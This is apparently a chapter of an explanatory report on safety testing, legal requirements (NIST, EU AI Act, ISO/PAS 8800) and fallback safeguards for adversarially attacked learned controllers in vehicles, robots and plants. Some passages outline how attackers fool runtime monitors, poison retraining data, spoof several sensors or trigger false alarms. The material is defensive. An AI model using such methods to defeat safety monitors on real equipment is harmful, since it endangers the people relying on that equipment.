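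## Safety testing, legal duties and fallback systems

Nearly all the power-grid experiments were simulations. An operator deciding whether to install an adversarially trained detector needs to know whether the results will hold on real equipment, and so does anyone buying a robot or a car. Test results can help with that decision if the tests use conditions and attacks similar to those the machine will face.

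### Tests that resemble use

Suppose a company adversarially trains the lane-keeping network in a delivery vehicle, and the network's robust accuracy under PGD attacks rises from 5% to 80%. The company still doesn't know whether the vehicle will crash less often. To find out, it needs to compare the vehicle with an otherwise identical one that has a standard-trained network and drives the same routes.

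This comparison can take a lot of driving. If adversarial training halves the crash rate from 4% of test runs to 2%, the company needs about 1,100 runs with each network for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Giving both networks the same starting positions, light and traffic usually reduces that number, because luck has less effect on the difference between them.

Testers also have to run adaptive attacks on the finished network, including kinds it wasn't trained on. The company should record how the attacker's success grows with search time. If success is still rising when the search ends, the network is less robust than the final figure suggests. The tests should also include some weather and lighting that are missing from the training data, as autumn and night were in the simulated drives.

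Safety tests should measure what happens to the machine in a closed loop, such as a crash or an overflowing tank. Hardware tests can reveal delays and sensor faults that the simulator leaves out, but testers rarely want to destroy the hardware. In the quadruped tests, for example, the researchers stopped each attack before the robot fell. A practical compromise is to run the same mild attacks on both the simulated and the real machine. If the results match, the simulator's results for more dangerous attacks are easier to believe.

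### How much a run of safe tests proves

If each run has a probability p of ending in a crash and the runs are independent, the chance of no crash in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest crash rate compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 200 safe runs, p is about 1.5%, so the vehicle might still crash as often as once in 67 runs. Lowering this limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 safe runs, and to one in a million, about 3 million.

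The 200 runs are weaker evidence if they resemble one another. If they consist of 20 runs at each of ten places, and the result depends only on the place, the company has only ten independent results, and the limit rises to 26%.

The calculation also applies only to conditions like those tested. Most of the standard-trained networks completed all 200 simulated drives in summer and winter, but these results don't measure how often the networks would crash on an autumn road.

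Attackers are a bigger problem for this method because they choose the conditions. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested a learned controller that had to keep a simulated F-16 level and within its flight limits. Random changes to the aircraft's state led to a safety violation 0.01% of the time, compared with 2.6% when an algorithm searched for harmful changes. At the 0.01% rate, a tester who made 200 runs would have a 98% chance of seeing no violation.

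Even 2.6% may understate the danger, because it is the success rate of a search. An attacker who has found one state that causes a violation can try to recreate it in each later attack.

### What NIST, the EU and ISO ask for

In its current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists adversarial training as one of three kinds of defence that have proved resilient. The others are randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves mathematically how a network will behave over a set of inputs. NIST warns that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs and takes a lot of computation, and it considers resisting attacks without losing accuracy an open problem.

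Clarysse and colleagues found that stronger training attacks produced less resilient models for masks when training images were scarce, so NIST's statement that stronger attacks produce more resilient models is too general.

In its taxonomy, NIST calls for testing defences with strong adaptive attacks and cites a group that used them to get around 13 published defences. Such attacks will often differ from the one used in training, so this comes close to recommending tests under unfamiliar attacks. But the taxonomy is guidance, so companies don't have to follow it.

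The European Union's AI Act is binding but less specific about tests. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Developers must include measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", and they may use backup or fail-safe plans to make a system robust. Adversarial training, a runtime monitor or a backup controller could presumably each count towards compliance. The article doesn't prescribe an attack test for any of them, and it leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage.

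Article 15 also requires developers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but doesn't mention accuracy under attack. A buyer could therefore learn how much ordinary accuracy a robust network has lost without learning how much accuracy under attack it has gained. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte and colleagues) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect their legal terms with the ones machine-learning researchers use.

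The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in water and electricity supply. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

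Article 15 will not apply directly to many cyber-physical systems even after those dates. Only a few articles of the amended Act apply to products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, and Article 15 isn't one of them. Section B contains the laws for approving cars, and a copy of the annex published by the law firm Hannes Snellman shows motorcycles and farm vehicles there too. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B, but machinery will still face similar requirements because the European Union has told the Commission to write them into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

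Carmakers have a more detailed document, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published as *Road vehicles* (2024). It applies to AI in the safety-related systems of series-production vehicles and addresses dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Its contents list includes safety requirements, virtual and physical testing, safety analysis, and monitoring in the field, with retraining and re-approval where needed. Manufacturers can use the document to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, but it doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

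The scope and chapter headings of ISO/PAS 8800 do not mention deliberate attacks, which vehicle makers address under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Article 15 does not require tests under attacks not used in training. NIST comes closest to asking for such tests, but its advice is voluntary.

### Monitors that predict danger

A manufacturer can also assume that the network will sometimes be wrong and add a safeguard to limit the damage, such as a runtime monitor, which checks the machine while it operates. Many monitors look for inputs unlike the training data and stop the network from making decisions when they find one.

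*Monitor and Recover* (Lin and Lee, 2025) objects to raising alarms over unfamiliar inputs, which are often harmless. Needless alarms have caused alarm fatigue in hospitals, and a driverless car can't simply stop making decisions. The paper recommends predicting whether the machine is about to break a safety rule instead.

Suppose a car must stay at least 2 m from any obstacle. The monitor predicts the car's path and calculates a margin:

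margin = smallest predicted distance − 2 m

If the smallest predicted distance is 3.2 m, the margin is 1.2 m. The monitor then allows for its own errors. If 95% of its recent predictions were within 1.5 m of the true distance, the margin could be anywhere from −0.3 m to 2.7 m. That range includes negative values, so the monitor raises an alarm. If its predictions had been accurate to within 0.5 m, it would not have raised one.

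The monitor uses adaptive conformal prediction, widening its predicted range when too many outcomes fall outside it and narrowing the range when too few do. This keeps the share of misses near a chosen level over the long run, however conditions change. But a long-run miss rate of 5% could still include an hour of fog in which most predictions miss.

Lin and Lee report that the monitor gave timely warnings of most violations by simulated vehicles, even in unfamiliar conditions. Continuing to train its predictor on new data reduced the share of false alarms. Their short paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and they say the method needs to run faster before a vehicle can use it in real time. A car at 20 m/s travels 10 m during a half-second delay.

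Attackers can also exploit continued training. NIST describes this problem in industrial plants, where operators often retrain intrusion detectors on recent data because normal signals drift. An attacker can feed in signals like those of a corrupted sensor during retraining, so that the detector later misses a real attack. Evo-Defender avoided at least this problem by retraining on attacks its own designers had generated.

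A monitor that relies on falsified readings can fail along with the network. If an attacker makes an obstacle 3 m away appear to be 10 m away, the monitor calculates a safe distance. Checking the input for tampering isn't reliable, since NIST cites research that bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Comparing independent sensors makes the attack harder because the attacker has to falsify both consistently. The detector that checked a robot arm's camera against its position sensors used this approach.

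### Controllers that take over near danger

The system needs a way to respond to a warning. One option is a backup controller that takes over near an unsafe state and returns control afterwards. Engineers can keep the original network for normal operation without retraining it, so its performance doesn't change while the backup is inactive.

For simple hazards, engineers can calculate when to switch. To the braking distance used for stop signs, they add the distance that the car covers at speed v during its response time t:

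v·t + v² / 2a

A car travelling at 20 m/s, with braking at 6 m/s² and a response time of half a second, needs about 43 m to stop. If the backup brakes whenever an obstacle ahead comes within that distance, the car stops in time whatever the network does. This assumes an accurate distance measurement and a dry road. If rain halves the braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 77 m. A backup that always braked at 77 m would interrupt normal driving in dry weather.

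A walking robot has no formula this simple, so Xiong and colleagues learned the switching rule and the backup from examples. They gave every state a safety score, such as the height of a robot's body above the minimum allowed. An algorithm then altered the robot's state slightly and searched for changes that led to a negative score later in the run. The researchers trained a detector on the resulting safe and unsafe runs. They then trained a backup controller, rewarding it for a high safety score and for reaching states that the detector classified as safe. At each step, the detector's output determines which of the two controllers to use.

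Across 20 simulated controllers, this combination, which the researchers call a shield, succeeded against 82.6% to 100% of attacks. The table gives five of the results, and its last column shows their second measure, the improvement under attack from using the shielded controller.

| Simulated system | Violations, random changes | Violations, searched changes | Shield's success rate | Improvement under attack |
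|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 0.01% | 2.60% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Helicopter | 0.00% | 0.26% | 100% | 100% |
| Humanoid | 0.38% | 2.00% | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| Hopper (PPO) | 0.41% | 5.27% | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| Ant (A2C) | 0.17% | 1.26% | 82.6% | 66.2% |

The aircraft results are good on both measures. For the humanoid and the hopper, the second measure is far lower than the first, so the success rate alone makes the results look better than they are. The detector may have learned to recognise the attacks in its training data but not what makes a robot fall in general, much as the Go programs had learned particular rings of stones.

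Xiong and colleagues report that the shield caused no noticeable loss of performance. In principle, false alarms could reduce performance, because the backup ignores the task and pursues only safety. These robots took 1,000 steps in a run, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of safe steps would interrupt the robot about ten times per run. An attacker might also trigger false alarms to stop a robot from doing its job.

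The training requires a simulator that can produce plenty of failures, because causing them on a real helicopter or humanoid robot would be unsafe. Neither the detector nor the backup has been formally proven to work. The attacks moved the simulated machine itself, as a bump or turbulence would, and the detector received the machine's true new state, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shield would work against an attacker who falsifies the sensor readings instead.

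### Recovering after an attack

If an attack gets through, the machine still has to return to a safe condition. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines recovery as bringing the physical state back to a chosen target while the system is running. For a car, the target might be a standstill anywhere on the hard shoulder. The survey covers only 30 papers published between 2014 and 2023, because most researchers have concentrated on detecting attacks.

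They distinguish "shallow" recovery, which repairs the input and keeps the usual controller, from "deep" recovery, which switches to a controller designed for recovery. By that definition, Xiong and colleagues' backup is deep recovery whenever it brings a disturbed machine back within its limits.

The simplest repair uses spare sensors. If three level gauges in a tank read 5.0, 5.1 and 9.0 m, the controller can take the middle value, 5.1 m, and ignore the false one without detecting an attack. But if the attacker controls two gauges and sets both to 9.0 m, the middle value becomes 9.0 m. Lu and colleagues note that attackers sometimes compromise several sensors at once to get past a defence.

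If no level gauge can be trusted, the controller can estimate the level from the last good reading and the flow in and out since then. Errors in the flow estimates accumulate, so if they shift the estimated level by 1 cm a minute, it will be wrong by 10 cm after ten minutes and 60 cm after an hour. The estimate may stay accurate long enough to close the inlet valve, but not to run the plant normally for a day.

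The controller also has to identify the last good reading. If the false data began five minutes before the alarm, the estimate has to start from a reading older than that. Some of the surveyed research is therefore about working out when an attack began. Recovery that starts only after an alarm doesn't help against attacks that never trigger one, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks are possible.

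Repairing a camera image is harder. Lin and Lee describe an experiment in which a program learned to apply a sequence of corrections, such as removing noise or adjusting contrast, to bring altered images closer to the training data. The program recovered part of the accuracy that image classifiers had lost to bad weather and image corruption, without retraining them, but Lin and Lee again give no figures. The experiment didn't involve an attacker or a moving machine. An attacker who knew the corrections could design an image that still fooled the classifier after correction, as attackers did against earlier defences that preprocessed images.

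### Whether it has happened outside the laboratory

The known failures of adversarial training come from experiments. Some involved real machines, including the follower robot that got stuck in hallways, but nobody was depending on that robot when it failed. Operational harm would occur if an adversarially trained component allowed an accident or a successful intrusion in a working plant, vehicle or grid.

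The real attacks that NIST describes targeted face recognition, phishing detection and malware classification. None of the affected systems controlled physical equipment, and NIST doesn't identify any of them as adversarially trained. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some of them with masks or deepfakes. A man in New Jersey later used wigs to pass the checks in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. The malware examples were demonstrations by researchers.

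The phishing example is a useful indication of how attackers behave. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using gradients or any other optimisation. Training on small pixel noise doesn't prepare a network for these changes.

Attackers have targeted physical equipment. Lu and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that reprogrammed industrial controllers at Iranian nuclear facilities. Adversarial training would have made no difference, because Stuxnet changed the control program itself and didn't need to fool a learned model.

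The lack of a recorded case is weak evidence that adversarial training is safe in use. NIST's list is a selection of prominent examples, and companies rarely publish how they trained a component. Even after an accident, investigators would need an otherwise identical network with standard training to tell whether adversarial training had contributed. They could run the recorded sensor data through both networks, but only until the two first chose different actions. After that, the network with standard training would have steered the machine somewhere else, and investigators would need a simulator to work out what the sensors would have recorded.
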